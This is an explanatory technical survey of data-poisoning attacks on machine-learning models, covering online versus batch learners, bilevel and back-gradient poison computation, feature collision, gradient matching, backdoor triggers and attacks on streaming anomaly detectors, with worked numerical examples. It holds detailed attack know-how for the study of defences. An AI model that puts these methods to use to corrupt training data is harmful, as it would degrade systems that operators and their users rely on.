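# Data Poisoning of Online and Batch Learners, and Why Attacks Transfer Between Models

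## What is data poisoning, and what makes a learner "online"?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning system learns from. An attacker can do this just by supplying some of the training examples, without breaking into the system or changing its code. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Such attacks are possible because builders collect data from people they cannot vouch for, such as people who write web pages, send email, or click on and rate items. Research on the subject now covers classical methods, deep networks, online learning and large language models, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026).

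Much of that research concerns models trained once and then used. Other systems keep learning while they run, and for them, when a bad example arrives can matter as much as what it contains. This is because of how a model learns from a single example.

### One step of learning

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which researchers usually write together as w. In the simplest case, w is a single number, and the model predicts a quantity y by multiplying its input x by w. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. For example, the squared loss ½(wx − y)² is zero for a perfect prediction and grows with the square of the error. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, which here is (wx − y)x. A model with a million parameters has a gradient with a million entries, one for each parameter.

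To reduce the loss, the learner moves w a little way against the gradient. The size of the move depends on the learning rate η. Such a move is one step of gradient descent. Take w = 1, η = 0.1 and an example with x = 2 and y = 4:

gradient = (1 × 2 − 4) × 2 = −4
new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

The prediction for x = 2 has improved from 2 to 2.8, and more steps on the same example would move w towards 2, where the loss is zero. Suppose an attacker has changed the label to y = −4. The gradient becomes 12, and the same rule moves w from 1 to −0.2. An example that an attacker has added or altered in this way is called a poison point, and the update rule treats it like any other example.

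### Fitting once, and updating on a stream

A batch learner fits a model once to a fixed dataset. It looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the examples, usually with a regulariser added, which is a penalty on large parameters that keeps the model from chasing noise. If it reaches a single best answer, the order of the examples makes no difference. (Neural networks, which train by many small gradient steps, only approximate this.)

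An online learner updates its model each time a new example or small group of examples arrives. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a standard version, online gradient descent. At time t the learner receives the example (xₜ, yₜ) and computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ, yₜ) + ∇Ω(wₜ)),

where ∇ stands for the gradient, Ω is the regulariser and ηₜ is a learning rate that typically shrinks over time. The learner uses each example once. After that, the example's influence survives only in the parameters it has helped to set.

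The toy model shows how this affects an attack. Suppose ten examples all have x = 2. Nine are honest, with y = 4, and one is a poison point, with y = −4. A batch learner using the squared loss ends at w = 1.6 instead of 2, wherever the poison point is in the list. For an online learner that starts at w = 2 and keeps η at 0.1, the poison point lowers w to 0.4. If it comes last, w stays there, but if it comes first, the nine honest examples bring w back to about 1.98.

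Whether an early or a late poison point suits the attacker better depends on how people use the model. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguished two settings. In the semi-online setting, engineers use only the final model, so the attacker wants a large f(w_T), where T is the length of the stream and f measures the harm, for example the error rate. In the fully online setting, every intermediate model makes live predictions, as in a tool that forecasts share prices, so the attacker wants a large total f(w_1) + … + f(w_T). If harm in the toy stream is the distance of w from 2, the late poison point does more harm to the final model (1.6 against 0.02), but the early one does more total harm (about 4.0 against 1.6) because it affects every model until the honest data bring w back near 2.

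Many systems fall between these two kinds of learner because their operators retrain them periodically. NIST describes detectors that monitor industrial control systems for attacks, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals while the plant is collecting data can train the detector to miss a real attack later. Each retraining is a batch fit, but the series of retrainings gives the attacker repeated chances, much as a stream does. The effect of poisoning then depends heavily on what the system keeps from earlier rounds. In *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper on systems that learn to recognise computer worms, Newsome, Karp and Song assumed that a system that had gathered ten samples and then ten more would learn from all twenty. They warned that if it learned only from the latest ten, an attacker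 could stop it from ever converging on a correct classifier.

Continual learning is the other intermediate case. Here the data come as a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset, and the learner no longer has the earlier datasets when a new one arrives. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed a family of methods in which wₜ is the choice of w that minimises

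(average loss of w on the data of task t) + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁).

The first term fits the model to the new data. The second penalizes moving away from the previous parameters, and the matrix Hₜ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. A very strong penalty keeps the parameters almost fixed, while a very weak one risks "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of what the model learned from earlier tasks. Such a learner trains in batch within each task and online from one task to the next.

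That structure weakens standard defences, most of which assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned. With twenty tasks of equal size, an attacker who corrupts one whole task poisons 5% of the data overall, but 100% of the data the learner trains on at that step. For this reason, *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) judged most standard defences unsuited to continual learning.

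### Describing the attacker

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) bases its version of this scheme on a taxonomy that Marco Barreno and colleagues began in 2006.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks into three kinds by goal. An indiscriminate attack raises the error of the victim model, the model under attack, on most inputs. A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might paste a small patch onto some training images and label them all "speed limit", so that the trained network reads any stop sign with the patch as a speed limit. A backdoor attacker must alter both the training data and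 the input, and NIST knows of no other attack in the literature that requires both.

The attacker's goal also affects how likely the attack is to be discovered. Routine accuracy monitoring will usually reveal an indiscriminate attack, whereas NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Terms vary between papers. Many, including *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), call indiscriminate attacks "availability attacks" and group backdoors under integrity attacks. Biggio and Roli also warn that some work on test-time attacks uses "targeted" to mean forcing one specific wrong answer.

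A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to study the worst case. Wang and Chaudhuri add that a defence should not depend on secrecy, since attackers can often reverse-engineer a system. For an online learner, full knowledge also includes future data, so Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker sees the entire stream, in order, before choosing what to corrupt. This is a much stronger assumption than that the attacker has stolen a dataset.

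A black-box attacker lacks the victim's data and parameters, and often does not know the type of model either. The attacker usually gathers similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, designs the attack against the surrogate with white-box methods, and then tries the attack on the victim. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning up to 2022 worked this way. Biggio and Roli argue that such attackers do know something, since anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware and can guess a good deal about its features and training data from that. NIST accordingly classifies poisoning through a surrogate as "gray-box".

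An attacker's capability is what they can do to the data. Most commonly, they can add to it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, pointed out that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but can often supply new entries, for example by sending malware to the honeypots (decoy machines) from which defenders collect samples. A stronger attacker can alter existing examples. Others can only change the labels, which is called label flipping. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the content but not the label. For example, a threat-intelligence platform may accept files from anyone and use antivirus software to label them.

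An attacker can also damage an online learner by reordering the stream. Suppose the odd example in the toy stream was an accidental recording error. An attacker who could only delay it until the end would still leave the online learner at w = 0.4 without falsifying any data, while the batch learner would stay at 1.6.

A budget limits all these powers. Papers state it as a number K of poison points or as a share ρ of the data. Cinà and colleagues call a share of up to 10% small and up to 30% medium. For continual learning, Hu and Duan describe the budget by how many tasks the attacker can corrupt, how large each corruption can be, and whether it shifts the average of the data or only adds noise around it.

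Limiting the number of poison points does little unless their values are limited too. In the toy stream, a single example with x = 2 and y = −1000 would move w from 2 to about −199 in one step. Learners therefore filter what they accept, and the attacker has to do harm using only examples that pass the filter, which form the feasible set. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner requires every feature to lie between −1 and 1 and every label to be −1 or 1, and moves any example outside those limits back to the boundary.

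### Poisoning and adversarial examples

Poisoning has a better-known relative. An adversarial example is an input altered at test time, usually slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong; the standard illustration is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. The two attacks pose different mathematical problems:

To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the model's parameters w fixed and chooses an input x′ close to x so that the loss ℓ(w; x′, y) is large. In data poisoning, the attacker chooses poison points P so that w(P), the parameters learned from data that includes P, serve the attacker's goal.

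Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe poisoning attacks as harder to derive than adversarial examples because the model changes whenever the attacker adjusts a poison point. An adversarial example spoils the prediction for the input that the attacker submits, whereas poisoning changes the model's parameters and can spoil predictions for people who have never dealt with the attacker, until retraining or later data remove its effect.

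An attack transfers when it is designed on one model, the surrogate, and succeeds against another, the victim. Transfer also takes two forms. To transfer an adversarial example, the attacker alters an image to fool the surrogate and submits the same image to the victim. Both models have finished training, so the attack succeeds if the victim makes the same mistake as the surrogate. To transfer poison, the attacker computes poison points on the surrogate and inserts them into the victim's training data. Success then depends on a training run that the attacker neither sees nor controls. The victim may be a different kind of model, the honest data around the poison points may differ and, if the victim is an online learner, so may the learning rate. Evidence that adversarial examples transfer therefore does not by itself show that poison does.

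### Origins

The field began with spam and computer worms, a decade before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks made it popular. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied test-time attacks, showing that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a simple filter. Attacks on training followed in 2006 with *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues. They attacked Polygraph, a system that gathered suspicious network traffic and extracted the strings of bytes that identify a worm. Polygraph's designers had reported that it tolerated 80% noise. Perdisci and colleagues had each copy of the worm send a decoy alongside it. The decoy shared random strings with the worm but lacked the bytes essential to the break-in. At 50% noise of this kind, Polygraph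 could no longer reliably produce useful signatures.

Newsome and colleagues showed in the same year that an attacker did not need false labels. Their worm carried unnecessary features, the learner built them into its signature, and later copies of the worm escaped detection by leaving them out. Under assumptions that favoured the defender, the worm reached 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter misclassify legitimate mail by poisoning its training data.

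These early attacks exploited the workings of particular systems. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked a general-purpose method, the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They used gradients to move a poison point step by step towards where it did the most harm. In their example runs on distinguishing two handwritten digits, one poison point among 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set was tiny and the results varied widely between runs, but a single randomly flipped label did much less damage. Targeted and backdoor attacks on neural networks followed in 2017.

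Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training data. They called this generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker would use a substitute dataset from the same source. Attacking a live system is harder. Demontis and colleagues note that many online services do not disclose their algorithms. An online learner's parameters also change with every update, so even a stolen copy soon goes out of date. The attacker can still add data to the stream, but must develop the poison on a surrogate model. It then has to transfer to a victim that will have changed again by the time the poison arrives.

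## How is poison computed for a model trained once on a fixed dataset?

An attacker who wants to damage a batch learner has to predict what model it will fit to the poisoned data. This makes poisoning a problem on two levels. On the lower level, the victim fits its parameters to the honest data D together with the poison points P. On the upper level, the attacker chooses P so that the fitted model does as badly as possible on clean data:

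maximise L(w(P)) over all P in the feasible set, where w(P) is the w that minimises F(w; D ∪ P).

Here F is the victim's training loss, including any regulariser, and L is the average loss on clean examples the attacker sets aside to measure harm. This is a bilevel optimisation problem. In a targeted attack, L is instead the loss on a chosen input, measured against the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the attacker minimises it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a min-min problem because the attacker and victim both minimise.

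Since P affects L only through w(P), testing each possible position for a poison point would mean retraining the model. Attackers therefore want the gradient of L with respect to the poison point, which gives the direction in which a small move adds the most harm.

### The gradient of a fitted model

Take one poison point with input x and a fixed label. When training has finished, the training gradient is zero:

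∇_w F(w(x); x) = 0.

If the attacker moves x slightly and the victim retrains, the gradient is zero again at the new fit. The left-hand side therefore stays constant as x changes, and its derivative with respect to x is zero too. Since x affects it both directly and by changing w,

∇ₓ∇_w F + (∇²_w F)(dw/dx) = 0, and so dw/dx = −(∇²_w F)⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_w F.

The Hessian ∇²_w F measures how sharply the training loss curves around the fitted model. The sharper the curvature, the less the parameters move when the poison point x changes. The other factor, ∇ₓ∇_w F, measures how the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters changes as x moves. The chain rule then gives the attacker's gradient, dL/dx = (dw/dx)ᵀ ∇_w L.

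Suppose nine honest points all lie at (1, 1), and the victim fits a line y = wx through the origin by least squares. The slope is 1. The attacker adds a poison point with label −3 at x = 3. For any x, the training loss and its gradient are

F = 9 × ½(w − 1)² + ½(wx + 3)²
∇_w F = 9(w − 1) + (wx + 3)x

The gradient is zero at w = (9 − 3x)/(9 + x²), which for x = 3 gives a slope of 0. The formula for dw/dx needs two numbers at that point:

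Hessian = 9 + x² = 18
∇ₓ∇_w F = 2wx + 3 = 3
dw/dx = −3/18 = −1/6

Differentiating the expression for w directly gives the same answer: (−3(9 + x²) − 2x(9 − 3x))/(9 + x²)² = −54/324 = −1/6.

The clean loss is L = ½(w − 1)², and its derivative with respect to w is −1 when w = 0. Hence dL/dx = 1/6, so the attacker should move the point to the right. The slope keeps falling until x is about 7.2, where it reaches −0.21. Beyond that, the point has more influence on the line but moves it towards a flatter slope, so the harm shrinks. If the feasible set ended at x = 5, the attacker would stop there, with a slope of −0.18.

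The result depends on the starting position. From x = −1, the same procedure climbs to x = −1.24 and stops, giving a slope of 1.21 and a clean loss of only 0.02, compared with 0.73 at the better maximum.

This is the gradient that Biggio and colleagues followed in their 2012 attack on support vector machines. The boundary of such a machine depends only on the training points that are on the margin, inside it or on its wrong side. The formula holds as long as no point changes its role, so they moved the poison in small fixed steps and updated the machine after each one. They started from a copy of an example in the class under attack, with its label flipped. The search halted if the point stopped affecting the boundary. In one run, a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

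Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu generalised the approach in 2015. According to *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), they covered a broad family of learners, including linear and logistic regression, and replaced the victim's training problem with its optimality conditions, which turned a two-level optimisation problem into a single-level one. They drew on machine teaching, the study of how to design a training set that leads a learner to a chosen model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) treats poisoning as the case where the teacher is an attacker.

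### Exact attacks on regression

Following the gradient finds a local maximum, which may not be the worst possible attack. Researchers have struggled to compute that attack. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reports that earlier exact work on ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large parameters) solved only toy examples to global optimality. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tested two-level solvers on regression poisoning with training sets of 100 points.

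*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives exact results for regression in which a line predicts a key's rank in a sorted list, which amounts to approximating the cumulative distribution of the keys. Some databases use such lines in "learned indexes", which compute a record's approximate position from its key and then search nearby. The larger the line's error, the longer the search. The attacker may insert up to K new keys, which must be unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest honest keys. Each insertion raises the rank of every key above it by one, so a single poison point changes the labels of many honest ones.

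For a single poison key (K = 1), Sato and colleagues proved that the most harmful key is always next to an honest one. As the poison key moves across a gap between two honest keys, the line's error never rises and then falls, so it is highest at one end of the gap. The attacker therefore needs to test only the ends of each gap.

For larger K, the existing method was greedy, inserting one key at a time and choosing the most harmful key at each step. Sato and colleagues showed that this is not always optimal, using the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, for which the line's mean squared error is 0.13. A greedy attacker with two keys inserts 12 and then 10, raising the error to 0.56. Inserting 37 and 38 raises it to 0.60, although neither is the best first choice. Still, in 3,000 test cases the greedy method always reached at least 93% of the largest possible error. Sato and colleagues also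 computed an upper limit on the error any attacker could cause, and in those cases the limit was never more than about 9% above the true maximum.

### Neural networks and back-gradient optimisation

The formula for dw/dx assumes that training ends where the gradient is zero. Learners with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss can meet this condition, because every such point is a best fit. Neural networks break the derivation because engineers usually stop training them before the gradient reaches zero, and even a small remaining gradient can spoil the computed direction. Their loss also has many points of zero gradient, and the condition does not identify which one training will approach. The Hessian has no inverse if the loss is flat in some direction. Even when the inverse exists, computing it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and the Hessian of a small digit-recognition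 network with 450,000 parameters has about 200 billion entries.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice et al., 2017) drops the zero-gradient condition and treats the victim's model as the result of a limited number of gradient-descent steps. Each step is a simple function of x, so the chain rule, applied from the last step back to the first, gives the effect of x on the final model. This calculation needs the parameters at every step. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the paper recovers them by running gradient descent in reverse.

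In the toy example, suppose the slope has settled at 0 and the learning rate is 0.05. Going back through one training step gives dL/dx = 0.15, two steps give 0.165 and three give 0.1665, close to the exact value of 1/6. Each further step back adds a tenth as much as the one before it, so the attacker can stop after a few steps.

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the method with an attacker who had full knowledge of the victim model. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of logistic regression. A more specific attack, meant to make the classifier mistake 8s for 3s, raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%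 with less than 4% poison.

However, adding ten poison points to 1,000 training images raised the error of the network with 450,000 parameters only slightly, while the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. The attack was the first computed through all the layers of a deep network, and its weak effect was an early sign that such networks resist indiscriminate poisoning.

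### Feature collision

Much of the later work on neural networks optimises a simpler quantity instead of solving the two-level problem. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the network's internal features. All the layers but the last turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and the last layer separates the classes with a boundary in feature space.

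Suppose the attacker wants the victim to classify a particular fish photograph t as a dog. The attacker takes a dog photograph b as a base and computes the poison image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term moves the poison's features toward those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog photograph, so that an honest human labeller will call it a dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. To fit the dog label, training shifts the decision boundary until the poison lies on the dog side. The fish usually ends up on that side too, because it is at almost the same place in feature space.

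Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on transfer learning, in which engineers take an existing network and retrain only its last layer. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in a separate attack, using a single poison image among 1,801 training images. Every attack succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points. An earlier method based on the zero-gradient formula, by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The network was easy to attack because its last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that transfer learning does not generally allow a 100% success rate.

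When the victim retrains all its layers, a single poison image fails. In an experiment with an aeroplane as the target and a frog as the base, training changed the early layers so that the poison's features returned to those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used many poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. With 50 such images, they made a small network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so the poison made up about 0.1% of the data.

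Feature collision depends on knowing the feature extractor f. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the method as reliable on white-box models, but two images that collide in one network's feature space may not collide in another's.

### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) attacks networks trained from random starting values, so no feature extractor exists before training. If attackers controlled the labels, they could add the target image with the wrong label, and every training step on it would make the wrong answer more likely. Its method, gradient matching, imitates this effect using correctly labelled images.

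Let g_target be the gradient, with respect to the network's parameters, of the loss for the wrong answer on the target image. Let g_poison be the sum of the same kind of gradient over the poison images with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the poison images, within a small limit, to minimise

1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖),

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For example, if g_target = (3, 4) and g_poison = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A training step of size 0.01 against g_poison then lowers the loss for the wrong answer by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, although the victim has only fitted correctly labelled images.

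Geiping and colleagues matched the directions of gradients rather than their lengths because gradient size varies greatly during training. They proved that if the angle between the attacker's gradient and the victim's full training gradient stays safely below 90 degrees, and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss. The angle condition may not hold, because the attacker computes the poison on one clean, fully trained network, whereas the victim passes through many other parameter values. In a test, the cosine of the angle turned negative after the early phase of clean training but stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data.

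These attackers knew the victim's architecture but not its random starting values or the order of its data, which is slightly less than white-box knowledge. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 90% of attacks succeeded against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. In the same framework, the feature-collision objective succeeded in about 1% of cases. MetaPoison, a 2020 method that traces gradients back through two training steps and averages over 24 networks, succeeded in 42.5%.

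The attack's success depended on details of training. Engineers commonly shift, crop and flip images at random during training. When the victims did this and the attacker had not allowed for it, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. It rose to 91% when the attacker included the same random changes when computing the poison.

Gradient matching also scaled to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Poisoning 0.05% of the photographs changed the answer the attacker targeted in 80% of attacks on ResNet-18. Computing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

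Such averages hide large differences between test images. Shafahi and colleagues found that attacks with 50 poisons succeeded against 70% of aeroplane images that the network classified correctly but with low confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. Researchers can now rank test images from easy to hard targets using only information from a clean model. The course of training on clean data gives a rough ranking, and finer measures estimate, for each wrong class, how far the model would have to move and how much poison that would take. An attack that does well on random targets may therefore fail on the hardest ones, and an attacker who can choose the target can do better than the average.

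### Why targeted attacks need less poison

Indiscriminate attacks on neural networks achieve much less with far more poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added three poison points for every hundred clean ones, so ρ was about 2.9%. They trained a second network to generate the poison in batches, updating that network with the zero-gradient formula and an iterative method that avoids inverting the Hessian. On the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, the attack lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network, the usual type for images, by 1.1 points. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points. The back-gradient method took 2,153 hours on the same MNIST network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points. Lu and colleagues also found that attacks weakened as the training set grew, even at a constant share of poison, so experiments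 with 100 or 1,000 training examples probably overstate the danger to systems trained on more data.

Weak attacks might reflect poor optimisation or a real barrier. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found evidence of both. They first chose a goal model, the set of parameters that the attacker wants the victim to end up with, and asked whether any poison could produce it. Training can settle at the goal model only if the total gradient there is zero:

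(1 − ρ) × (average clean gradient) + ρ × (average poison gradient) = 0.

The toy example meets this condition at a slope of 0, where the nine honest points contribute −9 to the gradient and the poison point contributes +9. In least squares, one poison point with an extreme enough label can cancel the gradient from any number of honest points, unless the feasible set excludes such a point.

To make logistic regression learn a goal model that gets the clean data wrong, an attacker needs a minimum amount of poison. The clean points push the parameters away from their goal values, and the poison has to counter that push. Only points that the goal model classifies correctly can do so, and their gradients eventually shrink as the classification becomes more confident. Measured along the goal parameters, the push from each poison point never exceeds about 0.28. If the goal model assigns every clean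 point log-odds of 1 in favour of the wrong label, each clean point pushes with a strength of 0.73, so the attacker needs 0.73/0.28, or about 2.6, poison points for every clean one.

For neural networks, a similar condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues obtained damaging goal models by altering trained parameters directly, then searched for poison whose gradients would cancel the clean ones. This worked much better than their 2022 attack, but reaching the goal models themselves would have taken about half the training data or more:

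| Victim and dataset | Accuracy lost, 2022 attack (ρ ≈ 2.9%) | Accuracy lost, 2023 attack (ρ ≈ 2.9%) | Estimated share needed to reach the goal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 points | about 23 points | 53% |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.5 points | 6.1 points | 71% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.1 points | 9.6 points | 49% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 points | 13.7 points | 56% |

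Part of the improvement came from extreme pixel values. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to the range of the clean data, the loss fell from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. The shares in the last column apply to particular goal models and are not general limits on the damage poison can do.

Lu and colleagues studied indiscriminate attacks, but their condition also suggests why targeted attacks need so little poison. The goal model of a targeted attack still classifies the clean data correctly, so the gradient from the clean data is close to zero at that model, and a small amount of poison can cancel it. Such a model usually exists because a large network can fit its training data in many ways, including some that misclassify one image outside the training set. An indiscriminate attacker wants a model that fits the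 clean data poorly, and nearly every clean example moves training away from such a model.

Gradient matching needs less poison to reach its goal than the 2022 indiscriminate attack, but more poison per mistake. On CIFAR-10, the indiscriminate attack used about 1,050 poison images and caused about 550 extra errors on 10,000 test images. Gradient matching used 500 poison images to change the model's answer on a single image that the attacker chose.

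## Which points in a data stream are worth corrupting?

How far a poison point can move an online learner depends on how much weight the learner gives to new data. The effect is easiest to calculate for a detector that flags network traffic too far from the average of past traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied such a detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. It turns each web request into a list of numbers, keeps a running mean of these lists, and accepts any request within a distance r of the mean. The attacker wants it to accept an exploit well outside this radius, so they send requests that drag the mean towards the exploit.

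The best poison point lies at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit, at distance r from the current mean. Suppose the mean rests on n points and the detector keeps all its history. The first poison point has weight 1/(n + 1) and moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i poison points the mean has moved by

r × (1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≈ r ln(1 + i/n).

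To move the mean by 2r, the attacker needs i = n(e² − 1) points, or about 6,390 when n = 1,000. If the detector instead gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/1,000, each poison point moves the mean by r/1,000, so 2,000 are enough. The gap widens quickly with distance. Moving the mean by 5r takes about 147,000 points in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

Operators have good reason to accept the weaker design, because normal traffic changes and a detector that keeps all its history adapts more and more slowly. Kloft and Laskov also examined detectors that store a fixed number of points and discard one whenever a new one arrives. Discarding the oldest point or a random one gave the attacker the same steady progress. The attack also progressed at a steady rate when the detector discarded the point nearest to the new one, although that rule had looked safer. In a test of the nearest-point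 rule with 250 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the stored points.

These calculations assume that all new traffic comes from the attacker. Honest requests pull the mean back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the attacker supplies a share ρ of the traffic and the weight is fixed, the two effects cancel on average when the mean has moved by rρ/(1 − ρ). An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by only about 0.053r on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 2r takes two thirds of the traffic. These limits hold only while the detector keeps accepting honest requests. If operators halt updates once the detector rejects more than 1% of honest requests, the limit for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises only to 0.063r.

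### Following one example through later updates

In the fixed-weight detector, the attacker repeats the same move at every step. A classifier is harder to attack because the effect of an example also depends on the data that follow. Wang and Chaudhuri studied a clairvoyant attacker, who knows all future data and can alter up to K of the T examples. The attacker tries to maximise either the final harm f(w_T) or the total harm over the stream.

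As in back-gradient optimisation, the chain rule gives the effect of example i on the final model:

∂f(w_T)/∂xᵢ = (∂f/∂w_T) (∂w_T/∂w_{T−1}) … (∂w_{i+2}/∂w_{i+1}) (∂w_{i+1}/∂xᵢ).

The last factor is the example's immediate effect on the model, which is proportional to the learning rate at that step. The middle factors carry that change through every later update, and the first factor converts the result into harm. In the earlier toy stream, with x = 2 and η = 0.1, each honest update multiplied any deviation by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. After nine honest updates, about 1% of the deviation remained, which is why an early poison point had so little effect on the final model.

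The products for different positions overlap, so the attacker can compute all of them in a single backward pass, with computation proportional to T times the square of the number of features. The error rate is flat almost everywhere and so gives no useful gradient. Wang and Chaudhuri replaced it with the logistic loss on 200 validation examples. Maximising that loss can get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same answer, so they flipped the validation labels and minimised the loss on those instead.

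The attacker must still choose which positions in the stream to alter. There are more than 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 examples out of 400, too many to check, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts. The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the example with the largest gradient in the stream and moves it a small step, until it has altered K examples. The Interval attack optimises K consecutive examples together, tries this at different places in the stream and keeps the most harmful block. Teach-and-Reinforce uses a share α of the K alterations on the first examples and spreads the rest evenly over the remainder of the stream. It tests α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

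### Where the attacks fell

The victims were logistic-regression classifiers learning from streams of 400 examples. One dataset was synthetic, with points from two round clusters in a plane. The other three contained handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and legitimate email. Each classifier started with weights already fitted to separate data and reached more than 90% accuracy on a clean stream. Wang and Chaudhuri averaged each result over eight runs and used three learning-rate schedules: constant, slow decay (proportional to 1/√t) and fast decay (proportional to 1/t).

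On the three real datasets, the online attacks did more damage than flipping labels at the start, at the end or at random. They also did more damage than computing poison for a batch learner and inserting it at random positions. The Incremental and Interval attacks worked best against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce worked best against the whole stream. The final model was easier to attack than the whole stream, and learners were most vulnerable when their learning rate decayed quickly.

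The attacks were much weaker on the synthetic data, possibly in part because the feasible set limits the length of each example. Every feature must lie between −1 and 1, so an example with two features has a length of at most 1.4, while one with 50 features, as in the image tasks, can reach 7.1. A longer example can move the model further in one update.

When targeting the final model, the Incremental and Interval attacks changed points at the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or decayed slowly, and at the start if it decayed quickly. When targeting the whole stream, Interval always changed points at the start. Incremental did the same under fast decay, but under the other two schedules it spread its changes more widely on the image datasets.

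### How a point's influence shrinks

The positions follow from two quantities: the size of the step when the poison point arrives, and how much of that step the later updates leave. For logistic regression, the update at step s multiplies any earlier change in the parameters by

(1 − ληₛ) I − ηₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ) xₛxₛᵀ.

Here λ is the regularisation strength, which Wang and Chaudhuri set to 0.4, I is the identity matrix, and pₛ is the probability the model assigns to one of the two classes. The first term shrinks a change equally in all directions. The second comes from the curvature of the loss and shrinks the change further in the direction of the new example.

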